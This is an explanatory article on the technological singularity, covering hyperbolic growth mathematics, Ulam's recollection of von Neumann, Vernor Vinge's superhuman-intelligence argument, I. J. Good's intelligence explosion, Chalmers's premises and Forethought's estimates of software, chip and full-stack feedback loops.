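# The technological singularity: what the word has meant since Vinge and Kurzweil, and what it means when said of immersive media

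## Where does the word "singularity" come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes so fast, or so deeply, that human life stops following its old pattern. Most people who use the phrase today are thinking of artificial intelligence that overtakes human beings, improves itself and leaves everyone behind. The word is older than that idea, and it now covers several claims that are easy to confuse, although a person can accept one and reject the rest.

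The best-known sense of the word is the intelligence explosion, the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 name for the runaway rise in intelligence he expected once machines could design better machines. Accelerating change, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil made famous, is the claim that technology improves along predictable exponential curves. Technological convergence happens when separate technologies come to share components, methods or products, so that advances in one help the others. Some writers expect enough convergence to transform life by itself. A historical boundary is a point, whatever its cause, after which human affairs can no longer continue on the old pattern or be predicted from it. Accelerating change is in some tension with a historical boundary in the strong sense, because it assumes that past trends can predict the future, and beyond such a boundary they no longer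 can.

Writers have also applied the word to immersive media, which surround the user's senses or overlay the physical world. The main examples are virtual reality, in which a headset replaces what the wearer sees and hears with a computer-generated scene, and augmented reality, which adds digital images to a view of the real surroundings. The metaverse is a proposed network of shared three-dimensional virtual spaces that are linked to the physical world and persist when any one visitor leaves.

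All of these uses borrow from mathematics and physics, and the loans are worth inspecting, because the original meanings are quite exact.

### Infinity on a definite date

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an otherwise well-behaved object stops being well behaved. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, because division by zero is undefined. *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (S)*, a glossary on the University of St Andrews' MacTutor site, cites an 1828 paper by George Green as the earliest known use of "singular point". Benjamin Peirce's 1846 textbook definition covered any point where a curve shows a "peculiarity as to curvature or discontinuity", including a sharp corner. Writers on technology usually need a narrower meaning, in which a quantity becomes infinite at a particular time.

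Two laws of growth show what this takes. Let x be some quantity, x₀ its starting value, t the time and k a constant. Under the first law,

dx/dt = kx,

the quantity grows at a speed proportional to its own size, like money at compound interest. The solution is x = x₀eᵏᵗ, which is exponential growth. Under the second law,

dx/dt = kx²,

the speed is proportional to the square of the size. In banking terms the interest rate itself goes up with the balance. With k = 0.1, an account holding £1 earns interest at 10% a year, an account holding £2 earns 20%, and by £10 the rate is 100%.

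The second law is easy to solve by looking at 1/x instead of x. Dividing both sides by x² leaves the rate of change of −1/x on the left and the constant k on the right. So 1/x falls at a steady rate, in a straight line:

1/x = 1/x₀ − kt, and therefore x = 1/(1/x₀ − kt).

A falling straight line must reach zero, and this one does so at t = 1/(kx₀), when x would have to equal one divided by zero. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and they call the moment a finite-time singularity. With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1, the singularity occurs at t = 10.

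| Time t | Exponential: dx/dt = kx | Hyperbolic: dx/dt = kx² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value |

The exponential quantity doubles about every 6.9 units of time, forever. The hyperbolic one takes 5 units to double for the first time, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. These intervals add up to 10, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times before 10 units have passed.

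A quantity that grows exponentially has a finite value at every date, however fast it grows. It also has no special date at which it "takes off", because it grows by the same factor over any two periods of equal length. The bend that people see in a plotted exponential moves when they change the scale of the axes. So exponential improvement alone does not lead a technology to a mathematical singularity.

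The two kinds of growth can be very hard to tell apart from early data. The second law uses a square, but any fixed power of x above 1 produces infinity in finite time. With a power of 1.1 and the same k and starting value, the singularity falls at t = 100. At t = 10 this quantity is about 2.87 and the exponential is 2.72, a gap of about 5% that noise could easily hide. Somebody with only the first ten units of data would struggle to say which quantity is heading for a singularity.

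At t = 11 the hyperbolic formula gives x = −10, which is absurd for a population or a stock of computers. Real quantities do not become infinite, so some force that the equation left out must take over long before the formula reaches infinity. In an idealised model of a bouncing ball, for example, the ball loses the same fraction of its energy at each bounce, and the frequency of the bounces becomes infinite at a finite time. A real ball comes to rest. A singularity in a growth equation is therefore good evidence that the equation will fail by a certain date, but we can infer little from it about what will happen instead.

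### The physicist's singularity, and the horizon around it

General relativity, Einstein's theory of space, time and gravity, allows for singularities, where spacetime itself breaks down. Physicists have trouble calling them "places", since location depends on the geometry that has failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), the most widely accepted approach is to call a spacetime singular if it contains a path that ends after a finite length and that no enlargement of the spacetime could extend. A traveller on such a path would have no spacetime left to move into after a finite time by her own watch. The curvature of spacetime, which people experience as gravity, may also grow without limit along the way. Many physicists treat singularities roughly like x = −10 above, as a sign that the theory has gone past the point where it describes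 anything. Others hope that singularities will turn out to be new physics.

The event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from beyond which nothing returns, not even light. Popular accounts often confuse it with the singularity, perhaps because a typical black hole has both. But general relativity fails only at the singularity. It works perfectly well at the horizon, and a person falling through would notice nothing. Her watch would run normally, and the crossing would be the last moment at which a signal from her could still get out. If she flashed a light at every tick, somebody watching from a safe distance would see the flashes arrive further and further apart. She would seem to freeze just above the horizon, with her light reddening until it was too faint to detect.

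Even matter of ordinary density can lie inside its own horizon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this would be true of water at its everyday density if it had the mass of a couple of hundred million suns, although the water would later collapse. No local measurement can find the horizon, because its present position depends on what will fall into the black hole in the future.

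Writers on the future have borrowed both the singularity and the event horizon as images for the failure of prediction, and confusing the two matters a little. The singularity fits the claim that all existing models of society will break down, while the horizon fits the claim that people on this side cannot see what lies on the other. The horizon is probably the better image for most writing about the unknowable future, but if history had an event horizon in the physicist's sense, the people crossing it would, awkwardly, have no way to tell.

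### Unpredictable moments before von Neumann

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell took the step from equations to human affairs in February 1873, earlier than most histories of the technological singularity suggest. In *Essay on Determinism and Free Will*, he told a Cambridge audience that some physical systems are unstable, meaning that an infinitely small change in their present state can produce a finite difference later, so anyone who knows the present only approximately cannot predict them. His examples include a rock balanced on a "singular point" of a mountainside, the spark that sets a forest alight and the "little word" that starts a war. He thought that living things have such points too, and that the higher their rank, the more of them they have.

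Maxwell's claim, like the modern one, is that prediction fails at singularities in human affairs, but the two differ in nearly every other respect. His singular points are many and small. He insisted that they are isolated and make up no appreciable part of the course of a life, so he thought people could still predict a good deal of human conduct. Prediction fails at these points because tiny causes have large effects, which requires no acceleration, and life afterwards goes on much as before.

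### Ulam's recollection of von Neumann

The usually cited origin of the technological singularity is a sentence in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of John von Neumann, a fellow mathematician and friend who helped lay the foundations of computing. Von Neumann died in February 1957, and Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958) was written for the American Mathematical Society. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. He wrote that the two seemed to be bringing humanity close to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form "could not continue".

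Ulam gives no date for the conversation. He puts the preceding sentence in quotation marks, as von Neumann's own words, but not the sentence containing "essential singularity", so the phrase could be von Neumann's or Ulam's own summary. He seems to have written it quickly. In a letter of 30 December 1957 (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958), he told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study, that he wrote the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. The sentence is already there, word for word as he later printed it. Oppenheimer replied in January that he would not change a word.

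The claim in the remark is fairly modest. Technology is speeding up, the way people live is changing with it, and together these seem to be leading to a break. Of the claims now made using the word "singularity", this is the closest to a historical boundary. Ulam gives no mechanism or equation, and he doesn't mention thinking machines or machines that build better machines, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata and Ulam discusses that work elsewhere in the memoir. Acceleration alone would not produce a singularity in the mathematical sense, since an exponential accelerates forever without reaching one.

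In the sentence just before it, von Neumann worries that civilisation may come to value abstract science less, that present curiosities may cease and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". Together, the two sentences suggest that he wondered at least as much about whether people's interests would change as about whether machines would surpass humans.

Two mathematicians might also have meant "essential singularity", a technical term from the study of functions of complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and so fill a plane instead of a line. The blow-up in the hyperbolic example is a milder kind of singularity called a pole, where the function grows in size without limit from every direction. At an essential singularity, the function has no limit, finite or infinite. The standard example is e^(1/z) near z = 0. As z approaches 0 from the right, the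 function grows to infinity; from the left, it shrinks to zero; along the imaginary axis, it keeps circling without settling on a value. On that reading, the remark would be about a future with no definite limit to extrapolate towards, and would have little to do with growth to infinity.

Ulam's next page gives slight support to the technical reading. He writes there that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of ancient history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical method of extending a function beyond the region where its values are already known. A singularity can block such an extension. But Ulam does not connect the two phrases himself, and "essential" is also an ordinary English word, so this is too little evidence to support a theory of history.

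Von Neumann's predictions were sometimes wrong. Ulam recalled that most of his guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about its military course, were amazingly good. But after the war von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely, almost immediately, and it did not come. Ulam suspected that his friend saw historical events in too exclusively rational a way, possibly because of an over-formalised game theory.

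The obituary sentence owes much of its later fame to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), who quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge observed that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself considered the essence of the singularity to be superhuman intelligence, far beyond the best human minds.

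## What did Vernor Vinge mean by the Singularity?

For Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, the Singularity was the arrival of superhuman intelligence, after which he thought people would no longer be able to understand where history was going. In a 2008 interview that David Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), Vinge recalled using the word on a panel at Carnegie Mellon University in 1982. He used it in print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he later called the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

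The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* quotes the piece in its entry for *Singularity* and gives no earlier example of this sense. Vinge wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Part of his complaint was that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. An author setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

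### The argument of 1993

Ten years later, at a NASA symposium, Vinge set out four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks and their users might "wake up" as a single entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. Vinge took the number of routes as an extra reason for confidence, but by his own account the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would hurt all three.

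Vinge based his forecast largely on the trend in computer hardware, which had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for decades. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants expected computers to match the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every eighteen months, the smaller gap takes about 15 years to close (2007) and the larger one about 50 (2042).

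Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also expected the software to be tricky to develop, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

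Vinge thought a Singularity required superhuman minds because human minds can absorb only so much. Without greater minds, he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He held to this view in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, in which the economist Robin Hanson (1998) gathered comments on the essay from thirteen people. In his reply, Vinge agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that even nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, would not lead to a singularity by itself. Tools and design problems would become so complex that progress would level off. So neither accelerating change nor technological convergence is enough for a Singularity in Vinge's sense, although either might help to bring one about.

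Vinge also denied that anything would become infinite, and he thought the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was that it suggests otherwise. He had chosen it for its sense of a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description.

Vinge argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Natural selection tests adaptations in the world, over generations. Humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still might leave humans as far behind as humans left other animals. In the interview with Orban, he said a "hard take-off" of about a hundred hours was imaginable, though he found it very scary and most of his friends thought it terribly unlikely.

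Hanson (1998), in *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims*, took the analogy to mean that progress speeds up with the processors that do the thinking, and he found that history fits this badly. Progress accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Over the last century, computers became enormously faster without much increase in the rate of progress. In the e-mail discussion that followed, a selection of which survives in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney replied that computers might still have supplied too little of the world's thinking to make a difference. His reply keeps Vinge's scenario possible, but it gives no rate of progress and no reason to expect a hundred hours rather than a hundred years.

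### How much would be unpredictable?

Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". He reasoned that superhuman minds will cause most of what matters after the Singularity, and that a lesser mind cannot model a much greater one, just as a goldfish could not understand an interview. On this view, humans cannot predict what these minds will do, so they cannot extrapolate from human history past the Singularity.

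Vinge stated the conclusion more strongly at some times than others. In a 1995 *Wired* article, he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point". By 1998 his core claim was only that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before.

Part of the argument is hard to dispute. The online article *Vinge law* illustrates it with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So a weaker player cannot predict all of a stronger player's moves, but can still predict, with some confidence, that the stronger player will win. Inferior minds may likewise be able to foresee a result without knowing the steps that lead to it.

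In chess, people can predict the result without predicting Deep Blue's moves because everybody knows it is programmed to win. If people did not know what a superhuman mind wanted, they could not predict the result either. How well they could predict the future would then depend a good deal on what the mind's builders knew about its goals, which is a separate matter from how intelligent it was.

Finney challenged the goldfish analogy by considering even simpler animals. Insects probably understand nothing, he argued, but their instincts amount to a rough model of the world that works tolerably well on humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and cockroaches thrive in human houses. People might likewise predict simple things about posthuman minds while missing nearly everything about their thoughts. This is a good reply to "completely unknowable", but less reassuring than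 it seems. A cockroach's instincts help it cope with people in general but can't warn it that they will invent insecticide, and people would most want to foresee surprises of that kind.

Hanson raised a different difficulty. He argued that once a creature can think at a human level, it can understand higher levels in at least a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had come to find a more moderate picture increasingly plausible. In this picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with a vast unconscious organisation underneath. Such a mind would resemble a human being with extraordinarily good intuition, which is fairly easy to imagine.

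Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhumanity, and the argument for unpredictability needs the strong kind. He called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman". Its thoughts would be familiar but too quick to follow. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind, as ours differs from a dog's. Vinge thought that a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would probably not add up to one human insight. He admitted that it was hard to say anything precise about strong superhumanity.

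At the 1982 conference, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec had objected that people who took part in the change would be able to understand it. He intended to "ride that curve" and expected to see clearly what was going on. Vinge granted that his own claim might be moot if people became smarter along the way. He still preferred "singularity" to "horizon", because a horizon suggests that the same traveller keeps walking. He wrote that a child develops from an embryo, but it seems odd to call the child merely an enhanced embryo. The wall is therefore relative to the observer, and it blocks the view of human minds as they are now.

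Some predictions would still be possible. Superhuman minds would have to obey physics and mathematics, and Vinge did not expect them to compute effectively with infinite numbers. He compared humanity to someone about to set off an avalanche who can still choose where to nudge it, which is useful advice only if some nudges are more likely to end well than others. This leaves the milder claim that the inventions and methods of much greater minds would be harder to foresee than those of any human successor. Hanson could accept that claim. He thought the radical part was the timing, because Vinge compressed into a few years a transformation that most people would accept only over a billion years.

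### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge thought intelligence amplification, which means raising human ability through interfaces, networks and tools, was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than the AI projects people usually imagine. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so it ought to be easier to extend that mind than to work out what a mind is and then build one. He believed amplification was already under way, mostly unrecognised by the people developing it, because every improvement in how people find and share information adds something to their natural intelligence.

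The essay lists several projects. Vinge wanted artists and computers to merge their abilities, with the machine as more than a labour-saving device. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and decision-support software that users would guide as much as they were informed by it. He also proposed interfaces that would free people from sitting in front of a computer, and noted that companies already had good commercial reasons to make them. Smartphones have since fit that proposal almost exactly. People who guide an image generator or a chatbot through successive drafts come fairly close to the joint art and the two-way decision support.

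Vinge had the highest hopes for the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. He wrote that it was progressing faster than anything else on the list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He thought the computer systems of 1993 would already have collapsed under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups where administrators helped one another. A slightly changed version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), keeps the proposal but omits the remark that the Internet might lead to the Singularity first.

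Vinge's most speculative proposal was direct links to the nervous system. He thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick from menus. At that rate, the electrodes might not need precise targets, since the brain could learn to use the connection. Tapping into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require a detailed understanding of how vision is wired and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones looked harder still, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes.

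Interfaces therefore count as a route to the Singularity only if they make their users more intelligent. An immersive headset would be a step along this route if it let people solve problems they couldn't solve without it, and the realism of the picture would matter only as far as it helped them do so. Vinge also wrote fiction about virtual and augmented worlds, but he did not claim in the essay that convincing illusions alone would be enough.

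Vinge never specified when amplified people would count as superhuman, and it is hard to say. In 1993, when nobody thought the Singularity had happened, he thought that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. Groups are even harder to judge. In the 1998 discussion, Damien Sullivan argued that companies already do superhuman work, since no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. Vinge himself recalled a man in a conference audience in 1982 who figured that this version of the Singularity had happened centuries ago. The threshold may lie far in the past if teams count. If only single minds count, a network would somehow have to be one mind to cross it.

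Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was safer than building AI, but he concluded that he could not be sure. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of deadly competition have also shaped humans, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder. By September 1998 he thought amplification was less likely than either no Singularity at all or a very hard take-off growing out of large numbers of small networked machines.

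### His symptoms and dates in 2026

Vinge described signs people should notice as the Singularity approached. He expected machines to take over increasingly high-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite, and true technological unemployment to follow. The first part is well advanced. In December 2026, AI systems write complex software and do research that only highly trained people could do a few years ago. The unemployment is harder to judge. Vinge specified in 1998 that it had to be persistent and that jobs moving to new sectors would not count. Distinguishing persistent unemployment from such moves takes years of employment records, and the most capable systems are very new.

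He also expected ideas to spread faster, so that even radical ones would soon become commonplace. He thought that a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture when he began writing, and about eighteen months by 1993. He conceded that this impression might only mean he was losing his imagination with age. News of a new AI tool can now reach much of the world within days, but this is weak evidence for the Singularity, because cheap, fast communication would spread ideas quickly even if no machine ever became intelligent.

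Artists have fared much as Vinge expected. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to produce spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. Image generators now turn a sentence into a detailed picture within seconds, at little or no cost. Many artists are unhappy about this, but they often complain more about lost income and the use of their work to train the systems than about the difficulty of impressing people.

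In his 1998 replies, Vinge gave his most telling symptom of a coming Singularity: how people build their most powerful systems. If they went on building large systems by deterministic software engineering, he would bet against the Singularity. If the most powerful systems came instead from non-deterministic, biological approaches, it was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe those systems in animal terms. This was an impressive forecast, and the timing was about right. Neural networks, loosely modelled on brain cells, took over AI research in the 2010s. Engineers train them on examples instead of writing out their rules, and researchers then run experiments to find out what the networks have learned.

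The thirty years ran out in March 2023, and the outer limit of 2030 is still four years away. In the abstract of the 1993 essay, Vinge predicted only "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence by the earlier date, so one could generously argue that the means existed in 2023 and people are still learning to use them. Whether the prediction holds also depends on what counts as superhuman. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Vinge described creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". The AI systems of December 2026 do not meet that standard, because they surpass the best humans at many intellectual tasks but still fail at some work that competent people do reliably.

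Such an uneven record fits badly with Vinge's ascending scale of goldfish, humans and superhumans. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues for a nonlinear model, in which a system can make odd errors and still have outstanding general intelligence, or excel at one kind of task without having broad ability. If that is right, there may be no clear day on which machines overtake people. Vinge allowed for something similar in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, saying that a slow transition might have a debatable beginning and end.

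### What failure would look like

Vinge also considered what evidence would prove him wrong. In 1993 he took seriously the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had both argued against machine minds. Penrose thought that consciousness depends on undiscovered physics in the brain's neurons. Broderick's *Excerpts from The Spike* reports Vinge's answer that if neurons use a physical trick, engineers can learn it too, though perhaps decades later. But if the critics were right, or if single neurons were much more powerful than most people supposed, Vinge expected hardware to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. He thought this would bring a golden age, but also an end to progress.

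By 1998 he thought software the likelier obstacle. He proposed, half in jest, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", Moore's law being the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Under the Counterpoint, the best that software can achieve, S, grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, H:

S = c log H, where c is a constant.

Each doubling of H then adds the same amount, c log 2, to S. If hardware doubles every two years, software improves linearly and there is no runaway. Vinge did not claim that this was true, and admitted that he had given no way to measure the effectiveness of software.

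In his 2007 talk, Vinge imagined how the Singularity might fail to happen. Software projects fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop wanting faster chips because nobody can make use of them, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though no physical barrier is in sight. Later generations call the period the "Age of Failed Dreams". In 2040, elderly nerds wander around their retirement homes asking where the Singularity is. Humanity might then return to a nuclear stand-off, enter a long and peaceful golden age, or repeatedly collapse and recover. Vinge feared that repeated collapse was much more plausible than the golden age, but he still regarded the Singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic future.

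Hardware did not level off on Vinge's schedule, and AI has given companies a use for almost as much computing power as they can buy. Progress could still stall later, for this reason or another.

On Vinge's account, superb virtual worlds could exist with or without the Singularity. In the future he imagines where it fails to happen, hardware for simple, regular tasks such as storing data is among the last things to stagnate, so people still get "extraordinarily good audio-visual entertainment products (but nothing transcendental)". In 1993 he had also expected impressive signal processing in a world where no machine ever woke up.

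## What is an intelligence explosion, and when would it run away?

An intelligence explosion can happen only through machines designing better machines, whereas Vinge's Singularity could also arrive by other routes, such as amplified human minds. Vinge quoted I. J. Good on how an intelligence explosion might run away. Unlike most claims about a singularity, Good's idea includes a mechanism, which people can express mathematically to work out when it would run away. Since 2026, they have also been able to compare it with records from inside an AI company.

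### Good's argument of 1965

Good had been a statistician on Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. He set out his argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", and it was later writers who called it a singularity. The argument is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
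2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He favoured building one, and his opening sentence is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

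Given the definition, the third step nearly follows from the first two. But a machine could be better than people at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself, because the next machine might be too hard for it to design. Good also compared his machine with individual people, while today's AI systems are built by large teams with enormous numbers of computers. To speed up such a team greatly, a machine would have to compete with the whole team, although its owner could run many copies of it.

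The fourth step is the weakest. An explosion requires each better machine to design a still better one, without the improvements shrinking or taking longer and longer to find. Good says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he doesn't argue that these conditions would hold.

He didn't need to assume a machine that was ultraintelligent in his sense. A machine that was superb at AI research but hopeless at everything else could still start the loop, so the explosion might begin well before anybody built an ultraintelligent one.

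### The premise that Chalmers added

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into smaller steps. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each step holds only if nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

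Chalmers allowed "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument could succeed even if nobody alive today saw the result.

He supported the first step by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and that engineers might in principle copy a brain. For the step to AI+, he assumed that people will build AI by a method they can extend. If more computing power and better training produced a machine as clever as a person, further improvements in both should produce a cleverer one.

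The step to AI++ depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. The machines are about 11 times as intelligent as the first one after 25 generations, and about 117 times as intelligent after 50. Now suppose the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Every machine still builds a better one, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Good's third step is true in both cases, but only the first looks like an explosion.

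Chalmers thought denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. Two years later, he was mildly disappointed that none of the paper's 27 commentators had focused on it.

It is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means, because nobody has a scale on which one mind is twice as intelligent as another. Later researchers mostly avoid the problem by measuring something else, such as how much computing power a system needs to reach a given score.

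### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

Whether an intelligence explosion runs away depends as much on the time between improvements as on their size. Steady gains of 10% per generation don't amount to a runaway if every generation takes ten years.

Suppose that an AI system's capability doubles in 12 months, and that each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The second takes 8.4 months and the third about 5.9. The total time for all the doublings is

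12 + 12 × 0.7 + 12 × 0.7² + … = 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months.

If the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. Capability would then become infinite at a finite date, as it does in hyperbolic growth. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the last, the second takes 14.4 months and the third about 17.3. Capability still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

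| Doublings completed | Months if each takes 0.7 times as long | Months if all take equally long | Months if each takes 1.2 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 24 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 60 | 89.3 |
| 10 | 38.9 | 120 | 311.5 |
| 20 | 39.97 | 240 | 2,240 |

So with a constant ratio, whether growth runs away depends only on whether the ratio is below 1. The length of the first doubling affects only the date. The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. After two doublings, the accelerating case is only six months ahead of the slowing one.

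No real process could follow the 0.7 column to the end. The fifth doubling would take less than three months. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives roughly three months as the time it takes to train a new leading AI system, so from then on each new model would have to bring more than one doubling. The 18th doubling would take less than a day and the 31st about 12 minutes. At some point, delays in building and testing would stop the ratio from staying at 0.7.

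An intelligence explosion would also eventually level off, because software and chips both have physical limits. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that better software could make AI training about a trillion times more efficient, a gain of about 40 doublings, before it approached those limits. Chips are limited because ordinary computing has to use a minimum amount of energy whenever it erases information. All these numbers are very rough.

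It could still be extremely fast before then. Forethought considers it conceivable that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it, could eventually double about once a day. It had recently been doubling about every three months. Part of the case for such speeds is that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so the number of fly brains, within days. Forethought admits that general-purpose chips may be much harder to copy than fly brains.

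### Three loops and three explosions

Good imagined a single loop of machines designing machines. Forethought divides it into three. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and other software improvements, which produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which then run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do everything needed to make more chips, from mining the raw materials to running the factories.

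Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect all the data they need from their own staff. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice outside the AI companies, and the experiments happen in the physical world. Chip production would probably come last, since it needs advanced robots.

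The loops add up, so there are three likely kinds of explosion. In the table, each includes the work of those above it.

| Type of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months, to train new models | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | Chip research and design | Many months, to make new chips | About 75% | About 18 orders of magnitude |
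| Full-stack | All labour in chip production | Years, to build factories | About 90% | About 23 orders of magnitude |

The percentages apply only if AI has already taken over the work, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They are judgements based on little data, but it is plausible that the explosion that could start soonest is also the most likely to fizzle.

An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen after a software explosion failed. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and the slower loops through chips and factories take over later. In another, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to sustain an explosion on their own, and a full-stack explosion starts at about the 2020–2024 pace of progress and accelerates over the years. People who picture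 a singularity as a single event in a laboratory tend to overlook these possibilities.

The type of explosion would also affect who held power. The owners of existing chips and algorithms would control a software explosion, and they might all be in one country or even one company. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and factories in many countries.

### How much does more research bring?

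A loop accelerates if r, the number of times output doubles when research input doubles, is above 1.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that the quality of software depends on all the research ever done on it, and that AI does all new research at a speed proportional to the software's quality. To double the quality, the total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, while the researchers have become twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

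2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1),

which is below 1 whenever r is above 1. The 0.7 in the earlier example corresponds to an r of about 2.1, and the 1.2 to about 0.8.

For software, Forethought cites estimates of r by the research group Epoch AI of between 0.8 and 3.5 across several areas of AI. After adjustments, Davidson and Houlden (2025) settled on 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the simple model, an r of 1.2 makes each doubling take 0.89 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took a year, the model would reach infinity after about nine years. With an r of 3.6, it would take two and a half years. With an r of 0.4, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and the loop would almost stop. The range covers nearly all the outcomes people argue about, so "about 50%" is a fair summary.

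Diminishing returns are the most common objection to an intelligence explosion. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones usually take more work. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers and Nick Bostrom don't justify those assumptions in their defences of it.

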